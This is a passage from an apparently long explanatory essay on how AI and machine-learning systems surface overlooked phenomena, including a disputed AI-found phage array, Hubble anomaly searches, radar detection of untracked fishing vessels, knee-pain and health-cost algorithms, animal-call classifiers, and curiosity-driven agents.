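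Mestre said Anthropic might have trained Claude on his conversations. The company replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology team can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he couldn't show that anyone had deliberately taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

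The ten failed searches are evidence against a strong version of either suspicion, provided that the team used the same model and instructions each time. If Claude had learned about the array from Mestre's drafts, the agents would have had a reason to look in front of these genes, but in those ten searches they never did. If the prompt had steered them to the array, they should also have found it repeatedly. A faint trace of Mestre's work in the training data could still have helped once. Mestre was also struck by a similarity in a later step, in which both groups used the same 2022 measurements of viral RNA to study the array.

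People clearly guided the work in a more general way. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its first author, Peter Yoon, had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Another author, Matthew Durrant, had helped lead the work on Evo 2. The team chose an enzyme family in which they had good reason to expect discoveries. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, however, considered it a real shift that the system received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting. Both points seem right, since one agent chose what to report after people had chosen where to search.

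### New to the literature, new to everyone, and important

Three claims about ART are easy to run together, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The pattern of the complete system was probably absent from published text. The 2021 article covered the enzyme and its neighbouring DNA, but critics haven't pointed to a publication that identifies the repeats and connects them with the partner gene. If Anthropic's account of its training data is also correct, a model trained mostly on text found something that its text didn't describe.

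Mestre's records and Shipman's comments make it very hard to defend the claim that the pattern was new to everyone. Scientists know many things for years before they publish them, so a gap in the literature can reflect a delay in publishing rather than a gap in human attention. Models may also be poor at telling the two apart. After an exercise that included bacteriophage specialists, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, tended to overestimate how new a minor variation on existing work was, and called the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

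Nobody knows yet whether the pattern matters. Anthropic hasn't shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that the short RNAs guide it to anything. According to Chip.pl, Dmitri Perrin of Queensland University of Technology sees a structural similarity to CRISPR but no evidence of a functional one. He adds that bacteria and phages have many related defence mechanisms, and that only CRISPR proved flexible enough for precise programming. Zhang, who read the report before its release, called the arrays "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation.

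How much ART matters also depends on the purpose. Much of the public interest came from the hope of a new gene-editing tool, and shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement. A phage biologist might care more about what the array does for the virus. In earlier measurements of a phage that infects staphylococci, the array's short RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA fifteen minutes after infection. That suggests the array is important to the virus, even if it never proves useful for gene editing.

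## Telescope and satellite data searched for things nobody had listed

The repeat pattern in phage DNA probably stood out because it resembled CRISPR, but scientists can also search for oddities without a famous example for comparison. In *anomaly detection*, a model learns what is usual in a dataset, and software flags anything to which the model assigns a low probability. Astronomers need this because they can no longer look at everything their telescopes record. Lochner (2026), in *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning*, recalls that Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered the first pulsar in 1967 by going carefully through all her data and noticing something odd. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will detect more than 10 million changes in the sky each night.

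### Why rare things are not always worth finding

A simple anomaly score, which *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) traces to a 1994 proposal by Bishop, is

*S*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that a trained model gives to the observation *x*. Language-model training uses the same quantity as a penalty, but here it ranks observations once training is over. Suppose a model gives a plain elliptical galaxy a probability of 1 in 2. It gives 1 in 100,000 to a gravitational lens, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into an arc. With natural logarithms the scores are 0.7 and 11.5, so an astronomer who starts at the top of the ranking sees the lens first.

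This reverses the effect of inherited salience. In the town example, traffic (40 percent of passages) would score 0.9 and the damp school (0.1 percent) would score 6.9, so an anomaly detector would rank the damp school first.

But faulty readings are rare too. If one image in a million has a satellite's trail across it, that image scores 13.8 and outranks the lens. Similarly, a misprint in the passages about the town might outrank the damp. *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3* (Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of how often faulty readings rank this high. The researchers took records of how the brightness of more than 2.25 million objects in the sky changed, and summarized each record in 42 numbers. Four programs then picked out the most unusual combinations. One repeatedly cuts the data at random and treats an object as an outlier if a few cuts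 separate it from the rest.

An expert examined the 277 outliers the programs produced. 188 (68 percent) were bogus, with causes such as errors in image processing or a known asteroid overlapping a star. Another 66 were real objects that astronomers had already reported, and the other 23 (8 percent) were missing from the catalogues.

Whether a fault is junk depends on the purpose of the search. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) applies the same kind of score to solar heating equipment, where engineers want to find the faults.

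The score also depends on how people describe the data. Suppose a catalogue has equal numbers of stars at every brightness from 0 to 100. A perfect model gives each brightness the same probability density (probability per unit of measurement), 0.01, so no star looks unusual. If an astronomer records the base-10 logarithm of brightness instead, the density becomes 0.023 at a brightness of 1 and 2.3 at a brightness of 100. The fainter star now looks a hundred times less probable than the brighter one, although neither has changed. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use this kind of change in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* to show that even a perfect model of the probabilities can't reliably identify anomalies without further assumptions.

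The way a program describes its data limits which oddities it can find. Lochner once helped build a search that described galaxies by their shape, so it could not pick out galaxies with unusual colours. Neural networks that learn their own descriptions generally do better, but they often place odd galaxies together in the middle of the data, where a standard detector won't flag them.

Many astronomers therefore combine these programs with human ratings. Lochner's tool Astronomaly ranks objects by how unusual they are, then adjusts the ranking after a person scores some of them for interest. Astronomers used it to discover SAURON, a ring of radio emission that doesn't resemble any known source and might be left over from a merger of two enormous black holes. A later version, Protege, skips the search for outliers and learns what its user finds interesting. Lochner suggests astronomers should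 "embrace the subjective nature of discovery".

The choice of tool makes a large difference even when the data and their description stay the same. Sreejith and Nichol (2026), in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, counted the useful finds among the first 100 objects each tool suggested. In brightness records, Protege found 83 variable stars and Astronomaly found 38. In galaxy images, Protege found only 19 merging or disturbed galaxies, while a third tool, PineForest, found 70.

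### The search of the Hubble archive

David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency (ESA) searched the Hubble Space Telescope archive with AnomalyMatch, a tool they had developed. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (2025), they explain that they at first wanted only to find more planet-forming discs seen from the side, which look like hamburgers or butterflies. They had three images of such discs to start from.

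Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues (2025), in *AnomalyMatch*, describe how the tool learns:

1. A person labels a small set of images as "anomalous" or "nominal", and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels.
2. The network also practises on unlabelled images. It classifies a slightly altered copy of an image, such as a mirror image. If it is at least 95 percent confident, the training pushes it to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy.
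3. The software ranks the unlabelled images by the network's score and shows the highest to the person, who confirms or corrects them. Training then resumes with the larger set of labels.

AnomalyMatch's score reflects how much an image resembles the ones a person has marked as anomalous, whether or not the image is improbable, so it differs from −log *p*(*x*).

The labels also changed what the search was for. The network gave high scores to some merging galaxies and gravitational lenses. O'Ryan and Gómez hadn't been looking for these but found them interesting, so they labelled them as anomalies too. Their training set grew to 1,400 images, with 375 anomalies, including 178 mergers and 63 lenses, and 1,025 nominal images, including star fields and camera artefacts. "Nominal" had come to mean that an image wasn't worth an astronomer's time, even if it was rare. According to Gómez and colleagues,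 one or two labelled examples are enough to push a type of artefact down the ranking.

The trained network scored all 99.6 million images in two and a half days. O'Ryan and Gómez inspected the top 5,000, which came to 1,339 separate objects after they removed duplicates. The main groups were as follows.

| Type of object | Found | Without an earlier paper |
|---|---|---|
| Merging galaxies | 629 | 417 |
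| Odd galaxies of no specific type | 164 | 104 |
| Ordinary objects, flagged by mistake | 163 | 103 |
| Gravitational lenses (candidates) | 140 | 86 |
| Objects that defied classification | 43 | 43 |
| Jellyfish galaxies, which trail long streams of gas | 35 | 18 |
| Planet-forming discs seen from the side | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting the mistakes leaves 1,176 anomalies. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) reports more than 1,300 "true anomalies", which is hard to reconcile with the paper. O'Ryan and Gómez count 810 of the 1,339 objects as undocumented, meaning a database search found no paper about anything at that position. Since about a hundred of those were ordinary objects, the number of undocumented anomalies is probably between 700 and 750.

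That is still a lot of overlooked objects in one of the most studied archives in astronomy. Most belong to types that astronomers had already named and the team had labelled, so they are new examples rather than new kinds of object. There were some signs that the network could find types it had not been shown. It gave high scores to lensed quasars, in which a galaxy's gravity produces several images of one bright source, before anyone had labelled an example. However, all five it found were already known. The 43 unclassified objects are the most likely to include something new, and O'Ryan and Gómez released them for others to study.

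A missing label can also make a system overlook unusual objects. Gómez and colleagues tested AnomalyMatch on galaxies that volunteers had rated in the Galaxy Zoo project. It gave low scores to some ring galaxies that at least 90 percent of volunteers had called odd, probably because it had been given no labelled examples of ring galaxies. The number of odd galaxies left to find also depended on how many volunteers had to agree. It was 704 with a threshold of 90 percent and 3,651 with 70 percent.

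A follow-up, *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam using AnomalyMatch* (Dima, O'Ryan and colleagues, 2026), used the tool to look only for gravitational lenses. The search started from 11 known lenses, covered 614,015 sources photographed by the James Webb Space Telescope, and found 58 candidates, 37 of them uncatalogued. An earlier search by eye had found 419 candidates in part of the same data, so AnomalyMatch must have passed over most of those, though many may not be real lenses.

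### Ships that were missing from public tracking

Satellite images of the sea bear more directly on neglected social problems. Many ships carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their position to prevent collisions. Researchers have used these signals to map fishing worldwide, but the signals amount to self-reporting. Rules on who must carry a transponder vary by country and type of vessel, and crews who are breaking the law often switch theirs off or falsify their position. Satellite reception is also poor along some coasts, and governments can restrict data from stations on land.

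Radar satellites don't need a ship's cooperation. They send out pulses and record the echoes, in darkness and through cloud. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, combined radar images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. Their system first flags a point in a radar image if

*x* > μ + *n*σ

where *x* is the brightness of the point, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness of the sea around it. The team set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and an *n* of 20, for example, the system flags anything brighter than 30. This is a basic form of anomaly detection, and it works well because the sea is fairly uniform and most of the bright objects on it are ships or structures. (The team excluded areas with a lot of sea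 ice, which also reflects radar strongly.)

One neural network then checks that the object is real and estimates its length. Another uses that length and the ship's surroundings, such as water depth and distance to port, to classify whether it is a fishing vessel. Finally, software searches for an AIS signal that could have come from the same ship. If there isn't one, the ship counts as "not publicly tracked".

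Paolo and colleagues found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other vessels. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how common fishing vessels are. In tests, they classified fishing vessels with about 90 percent accuracy.

Many of the missing vessels were around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. Almost none of the vessels off Bangladesh appeared in public tracking. Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing in the AIS data, but 70 percent of the fishing vessels on the radar map were in Asia. The AIS data also showed more than ten times as many hours of fishing in European countries' Mediterranean waters as in African countries', while the radar images showed fairly balanced numbers of fishing vessels in the north and south of the sea. A model trained on AIS, or on reports based on it, would have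 learned that fishing was concentrated where ships reported themselves.

### How a count of ships becomes a problem

A radar echo doesn't show whether a ship is allowed to be where it is, and a vessel that isn't publicly tracked isn't necessarily illegal. *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden*, a statement from Global Fishing Watch, which led the research, notes that the law doesn't require all boats to broadcast their position. Some of the untracked vessels may also report to their own governments through private systems.

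Paolo and colleagues had to compare the ships' positions with boundaries and rules that people had made to identify possible lawbreaking. Untracked fishing vessels appeared in the Galápagos Marine Reserve more than five times a week on average, and in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park more than 20 times. From 2017 to 2019, the waters off the west of the Korean Peninsula had the world's highest density of fishing vessels, at about 40 per 1,000 square kilometres. The number of vessels there peaked every May, when China suspends fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85 percent when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. The timing is suspicious, but the team calls such places only potential hotspots of illegal fishing.

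Overfishing requires different evidence, because radar counts vessels, not fish. Paolo and colleagues cite United Nations figures showing that people fish a third of the world's stocks beyond sustainable levels. Those figures depend on a standard for how much fishing a stock can sustain, which satellite images don't provide. Measuring a condition also doesn't establish whether it is a problem.

People also worried about illegal fishing long before this map existed. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* cites estimates that illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing costs the world between $10 billion and $25 billion a year. The radar map showed where to look for this known problem, and how misleading public tracking had been about its location.

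### What the sensors miss

The satellite data also has gaps. The radar images that Paolo and colleagues used cover little more than 15 percent of the ocean, though that area contains more than three quarters of industrial activity at sea. The team also left out much of the Arctic and Antarctic, and waters within a kilometre of shore, where rocks and uncertain coastlines cause false detections.

Coastal results can't be assumed to hold in the open ocean. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) used radar to study vessels fishing far from land with long lines of baited hooks. Vessels that didn't broadcast their positions accounted for about 35 percent of this activity north of Madagascar, but only 10 percent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

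The system also misses more small vessels than large ones. Paolo and colleagues measured this by checking the radar images against ships that were broadcasting their positions. The system detected more than 95 percent of vessels over 50 metres long and around 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but only about 60 percent of those between 15 and 20 metres. Most boats under 15 metres don't appear, especially if they are made of wood or fibreglass, which reflect radar less strongly than metal.

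Most small-scale fishing boats are therefore missing from the map. Paolo and colleagues hope the map will show industrial vessels entering the waters these boats fish, but others will have to count the small boats.

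## Patients' pain and animal calls as training signals

No sensor directly measures how much a person or an animal is suffering. Medical models usually rely on experts' judgments instead, learning to reproduce a radiologist's diagnosis or a doctor's decision to prescribe a drug. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* points out that this approach treats the expert's assessment as the truth, which limits the model to what today's clinicians can do. As an example of a better approach, it cites a 2021 study in which Pierson and colleagues trained a network on patients' reports of their own knee pain.

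### Knee pain that X-ray grades don't explain

Osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joints, affects the knees of more than a tenth of Americans over 60. Radiologists commonly grade its severity from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed in the 1950s from studies of white British people. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade.

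One obvious explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that the knees have damage that the grades miss. The answer affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy can help only with causes inside the knee.

The team used data on 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Over four years, these people had repeated X-rays and answered questions about pain during activities such as fully straightening the knee. Their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (the worst pain) to 100 (none). Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the other patients, nearly all of whom were white.

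The network received an X-ray and predicted the pain score, *y*. Training lowered this penalty:

(*y* − ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (*c*ⱼ − ĉⱼ)²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted pain score, ŷ. The second adds up the network's errors on 19 features that radiologists had graded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and λ sets how much these errors count. The radiologists' categories therefore still helped teach the network what to look at, but the team chose the network's settings, including λ, by how well it predicted pain. The team trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

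To find out how much of the racial gap each measure accounted for, the team fitted the equation

pain score = α + β × group + γ × severity

where group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for the others. β is then the gap that remains between patients with equally severe disease, according to whichever measure of severity goes into the equation. The team repeated this for income and education.

| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same X-ray grade | Gap at the same network prediction |
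|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

The network accounted for nearly five times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grades did, but more than half of the gap remained. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* therefore goes too far in describing the network as having eliminated racial disparities in X-ray assessment.

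The network's predictions tracked pain even among patients of the same race, income group and education, so it wasn't just recognizing a patient's race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. The predictions were also equally informative about pain after the team adjusted for all 19 known features, which suggests the network wasn't just weighting those features differently.

Networks accounted for more of the racial gap when their training data included Black patients. Those trained on mixed groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, while a network trained on a group of the same size with no Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much.

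The team couldn't determine what the network detects in the knee. Some of it might be a result of pain rather than a cause, such as the way a patient stands for the X-ray. The network is also a poor guide to any one patient's pain, since it explains only 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grades.

### Why training on the grades would have missed this

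Suppose two knees are both grade 1, but one patient reports a pain score of 90 and the other 60. A model trained on the grades has no error if it predicts 1 for both, so training doesn't push it to distinguish the images. A model trained on the pain scores that predicts 75 for both has a squared error of 225 on each. It can lower its total error only by using a difference between the X-rays.

A network that predicted the radiologists' grades perfectly would leave the racial gap at 9.7 points, the same as with the grades themselves. As a check on its methods, the team trained a network of the same design to predict the grades, and it explained 87 percent of the variation in them, which is a success by the usual standard. A language model trained on radiologists' reports would probably have the same problem, because radiologists describe the features they have learned to consider important.

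People influenced the pain scores too, since someone chose which activities the questionnaire asked about. But patients could report pain whether or not an expert could explain it.

### When health costs stood in for health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a training signal that had the opposite effect. The paper examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm doesn't use race. It predicts a patient's medical costs for the next year from their insurance claims for the current one, and the health systems treat high predicted costs as a sign of high need.

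Cost is a *proxy* here, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The scores predicted cost accurately for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

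The scores were much less accurate about health. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The health system spends an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination. If two patients are equally ill but one receives less care, a model that predicts costs correctly will give that patient a lower score. A better network or more data would only make the model match the spending pattern more closely.

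To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The share of Black patients among the top 3 percent of scores was

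- 14.1 percent when the model predicted total costs
- 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays
- 26.7 percent when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

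Doctors could correct the algorithm, because they made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme. But 19.2 percent of the patients who joined were Black, barely more than the 18.3 percent expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool for spotting distorted targets and reports that the tool could identify the least biased of these three targets from the records of just 1,024 patients, although people still had to supply the candidates.

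The cost algorithm and the knee network both learned from records with little or no prose, so avoiding text can't explain why one hid a problem that the other helped to reveal. The pain scores contained information that the experts' grades lacked, whereas the costs were low partly because the health system had neglected people, which made neglect look like good health. Hiding the problem may be the more typical outcome. A 2022 review, *Assessing Pain Research*, calls the knee result uncommon, because machine learning on data from an unequal system more often preserves or widens the inequalities.

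### Reading animals' states from their calls

Animals can't tell us how they feel, so people have to decide which of their states are good and which are bad before a model can learn to tell them apart. In *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter*, Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues (2022) made these judgments for 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, which five research groups had recorded in 19 kinds of situation.

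The researchers labelled the calls using what they call "intuitive inference". They labelled every call made in a situation as negative if pigs avoid that situation and it would reduce an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing in nature, as with isolation, fights and castration. They labelled calls as positive if the situation was one that pigs seek out and that would improve those chances, such as nursing, huddling together or reunion with other pigs.

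Briefer and colleagues turned each call into a spectrogram, an image of how its frequencies change over time, and trained an image-recognition network on 70 percent of these images. The network labeled 91.5 percent of the remaining calls correctly. A simpler method based on four measurements, including a call's length, labeled 61.7 percent correctly, compared with 50.5 percent expected by chance.

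The 91.5 percent accuracy is probably an overestimate. The researchers split the calls randomly between training and testing, and with an average of 18 calls per pig, the network must often have been tested on pigs whose other calls it had trained on. They also kept the version of the network that did best on the test calls. About 69 percent of the calls were negative, so a program that labeled every call negative would be right that often. Further checks suggested that background noise wasn't responsible for the result, but the network separated some reunion calls into clusters, possibly because two teams had recorded them.

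Models that detect pain in animals can be much less accurate on animals that were not in their training data. In *Automated acute pain prediction in domestic goats*, Chiavaccini, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect pain in video recordings. Accuracy was about 80 percent with ordinary ways of dividing the data, but only a little above 60 percent when the models were tested on new goats.

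Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, kept individual animals apart in this way. They used 3,181 calls from pigs, wild boars, cows, sheep, goats, horses and Przewalski's horses, and trained one model for all seven species. Its accuracy was 89.5 percent. Always answering "negative" would have scored 81 percent, so a fairer measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of call:

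(75.0% + 92.8%) / 2 = 83.9%

Here the model identified 75.0 percent of positive calls and 92.8 percent of negative ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is better evidence than the pig study's, although Lefèvre and colleagues chose how to divide the animals partly by how well the model performed, which may have raised the score. They also didn't report a test on a species missing from the training data.

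According to a 2025 review, *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, animals' voices reflect arousal (how worked up an animal is) fairly reliably, but the evidence that they reflect whether the feeling is pleasant is less clear. Castration and slaughter are intense as well as unpleasant, so the pig network may have learned partly to recognize intensity. Lefèvre and colleagues reduced this problem by using only contact calls, which animals make to keep in touch with each other, and excluding situations of extreme fear or distress.

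### Using an event as the label

Pain researchers can sometimes take the label from an event, such as surgery. *Comparison between AI and human expert performance in acute pain assessment* (2025) labelled videos of 48 sheep "no pain" if they were filmed before surgery and "pain" if they were filmed after. Four veterinary experts scored the same sheep. The study measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "pain" recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no pain" one.

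The AI system did better than the experts when both used images of the face. The difference was 0.115, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Pain Assessment in Animals* (2023). The system roughly equalled the experts when they used the best established scale, which covers the sheep's wider behaviour. As with the knees, the system could beat the experts because it was trained to predict something other than their opinion. The label is still an assumption, because a sheep that has just had surgery might also be drowsy or hungry, and a model could learn to recognize that instead of pain.

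Many other systems automate "grimace scales", which people devised to score pain in animals' faces. *Faces of time*, a 2025 review, reports that the scores from a system for mice had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores. Agreement with human scores can't show that a machine surpasses people, though the review treats it as evidence that the system could match and even surpass them.

Human knowledge can also help when data is scarce. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* reports about 77 percent accuracy in detecting pain in cats from facial measurements that people had selected, such as ear position, and about 65 percent for networks that learned from the images alone.

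### What these systems can show about animals' interests

If a call classifier works on new animals and farms, it could monitor a barn around the clock and alert someone to a fight at night. It might also help people learn about situations that nobody had labelled. For example, if pigs in a new type of pen made calls much like those of isolated pigs, that would be a reason to investigate the pen.

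But the classifier can't correct the original labels. If the researchers had wrongly labelled an unpleasant situation as positive, the network would have learned to classify those calls as positive, and its accuracy would have looked just as good. Briefer and colleagues noticed that the network grouped a few calls with those of the opposite label, and suggested that they might have misjudged the animals' state in those cases, but they had no reports from the pigs themselves to check this against. A classifier of calls also misses animals that suffer in silence, and a "negative" label doesn't show how bad a state is or how much weight people should give it.

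### Who suspected the problem first

Years before Pierson and colleagues trained their network, patients were reporting their knee pain, and researchers had documented the racial gap in that pain and the failure of X-ray grades to explain it. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, the gap had already led some people to wonder whether stress played a role. The team built the network to test the competing explanations, and it provided evidence that much of the pain came from the knee.

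Researchers had also known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The cost algorithm showed no sign of a problem because it predicted cost accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing its scores with diagnoses and blood tests, which it had not been trained to predict.

The researchers had classified castration as a negative experience for the pigs before they gave the network any calls. Most European farms still routinely castrate male piglets, according to the 2026 study *Dark Triad Traits Affect the Perception of Emotions in Animal Calls*.

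## Agents that choose their own tasks and experiments

The pig researchers had to decide which situations were bad for an animal before a network could learn from its calls. Some systems make more of the decisions themselves, such as what to practise, which experiment to run next, or what to do when nobody has given them a task, but they still need a rule for choosing among the options.

### Rewarding whatever is hard to predict

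One rule uses no human text at all. It rewards an agent for *curiosity*, in the narrow sense of finding things it can't predict. While the agent explores a game or a simulated building, a neural network predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The reward is the size of the error:

*r* = ‖*ŝ* − *s*‖²

Here *ŝ* is the predicted observation and *s* is the real one, both written as lists of numbers. The network learns from its errors, so the agent gradually stops getting reward in familiar places and has to go elsewhere for more.

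Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991, and it became popular again in 2017, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), curious agents learned to play many Atari games without ever receiving the score, and two of them playing Pong against each other learned to keep rallies going. One reason the study gives for this success is that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. An agent that looks for novelty in such a game therefore tends to follow a path that a person laid out.

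The rule fails when part of the world is random. Suppose a screen in the building shows a new coin toss at every step, recorded as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 however long the network trains, while the error for a blank wall soon falls to zero. The agent therefore gets the most reward by standing in front of the screen, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. When the 2018 study put a noisy TV in a maze, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

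*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured the harm to learning in a grid of 900 squares. Half of the squares were predictable, and the other half produced 200 new random binary digits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, agents with the basic curiosity reward still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half. Guessing 0.5 for each of 200 binary digits gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, so the agents had learned almost nothing about the predictable squares.

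Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the agent for *improving* its predictions. The agent then earns nothing for watching a coin toss, because its error stays at 0.25. This version brought the error in the grid down to 2.94. Other traps remain. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a screen that shows an endless series of new pictures. Such a screen could hold an agent forever, even if the agent's reward let it ignore a screen flipping between a few old pictures.

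For neglected social problems, the opposite failure is probably more serious. If damp in a school makes about the same number of children ill every winter, a network can learn the pattern, and then neither version of the reward gives the agent any reason to look at the problem again. Many long-standing problems are predictable, which is partly why people also stop noticing them.

### Rewarding tasks of the right difficulty

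A second rule has the system invent its own exercises and rewards it for making them hard but possible. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it must work out the output without running anything. In two other kinds of exercise, the solver must find an input that leads to a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples of its behavior. Python checks the answers, so this is another form of learning from verifiable rewards.

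The solver tries each exercise several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

- 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − *s* otherwise.

With eight attempts, an exercise that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, one that it gets right four times earns 0.5, and one that it always or never gets right earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for a single success. Both are true in a sense, because very hard exercises usually produce no successes at all. If the solver's true chance of success is *p* and it makes *n* attempts, the proposer's average reward is

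(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this peaks at a *p* of about 0.26, so the proposer does best with exercises that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

Zhao and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model beat earlier models that had trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems by 1.8 percentage points on a combined average for mathematics and code. Its average on mathematics rose by 15.2 points even though it had practised only on programs. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, because the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

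Difficulty is also a poor guide to what is worth learning. If an exercise requires guessing which of four equally likely answers is right, the solver will succeed about a quarter of the time and the proposer will receive nearly the maximum reward, though there is nothing to learn. Even when an exercise does teach something, the reward doesn't depend on whether it is useful. Zhao and colleagues decided in advance what would be useful by choosing three kinds of Python puzzles, which they expected to improve reasoning in general.

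### Asking a language model what is interesting

*OMNI* (2023) addresses this difficulty. A robot in a simulated kitchen could practise moving a cup one centimetre to the left, then two centimetres, and so on, and each task would be new and learnable. People can easily see that this is pointless, but nobody has found a formula that captures why. OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that the model has learned what interests people from the large amount of human writing it was trained on.

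A later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has language models write computer code for new tasks and the simulated worlds they take place in. The system compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting, a term its instructions explain with words such as novel, surprising and worthwhile. The paper likens this to a researcher checking the literature before publishing an idea.

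This deliberately reintroduces patterns of attention inherited from humans. The archive pushes the system away from what it has already done, regardless of what people have written about it. But the test of whether a task is worthwhile relies on a model of human opinion, so it may filter out tasks that people would overlook. That judgment can still be useful, as it was when an agent searching DNA stopped at an array because it looked like CRISPR. Prediction error and difficulty depend less on human opinion, but neither can show that a sick child matters more than a cup one centimetre out of place.

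### Research agents and the people who set their goals

Agents that do scientific research combine these rules with practical goals, such as maximizing a score or treating a disease. One of the first was the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024. People give it code from an area of machine learning, and it proposes ideas, rates them for interest and novelty, runs the experiments and writes a paper, which a language model then reviews. Later systems have produced more useful results, and they vary in how they divide the work between people and AI.

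| System | Who set the goal | Who chose the experiments | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | People chose the research area | The system | A language model acting as reviewer |
| Co-Scientist (2026) | Google's researchers chose three medical problems | The system proposed hypotheses to test | Laboratory tests on cells, for leukaemia |
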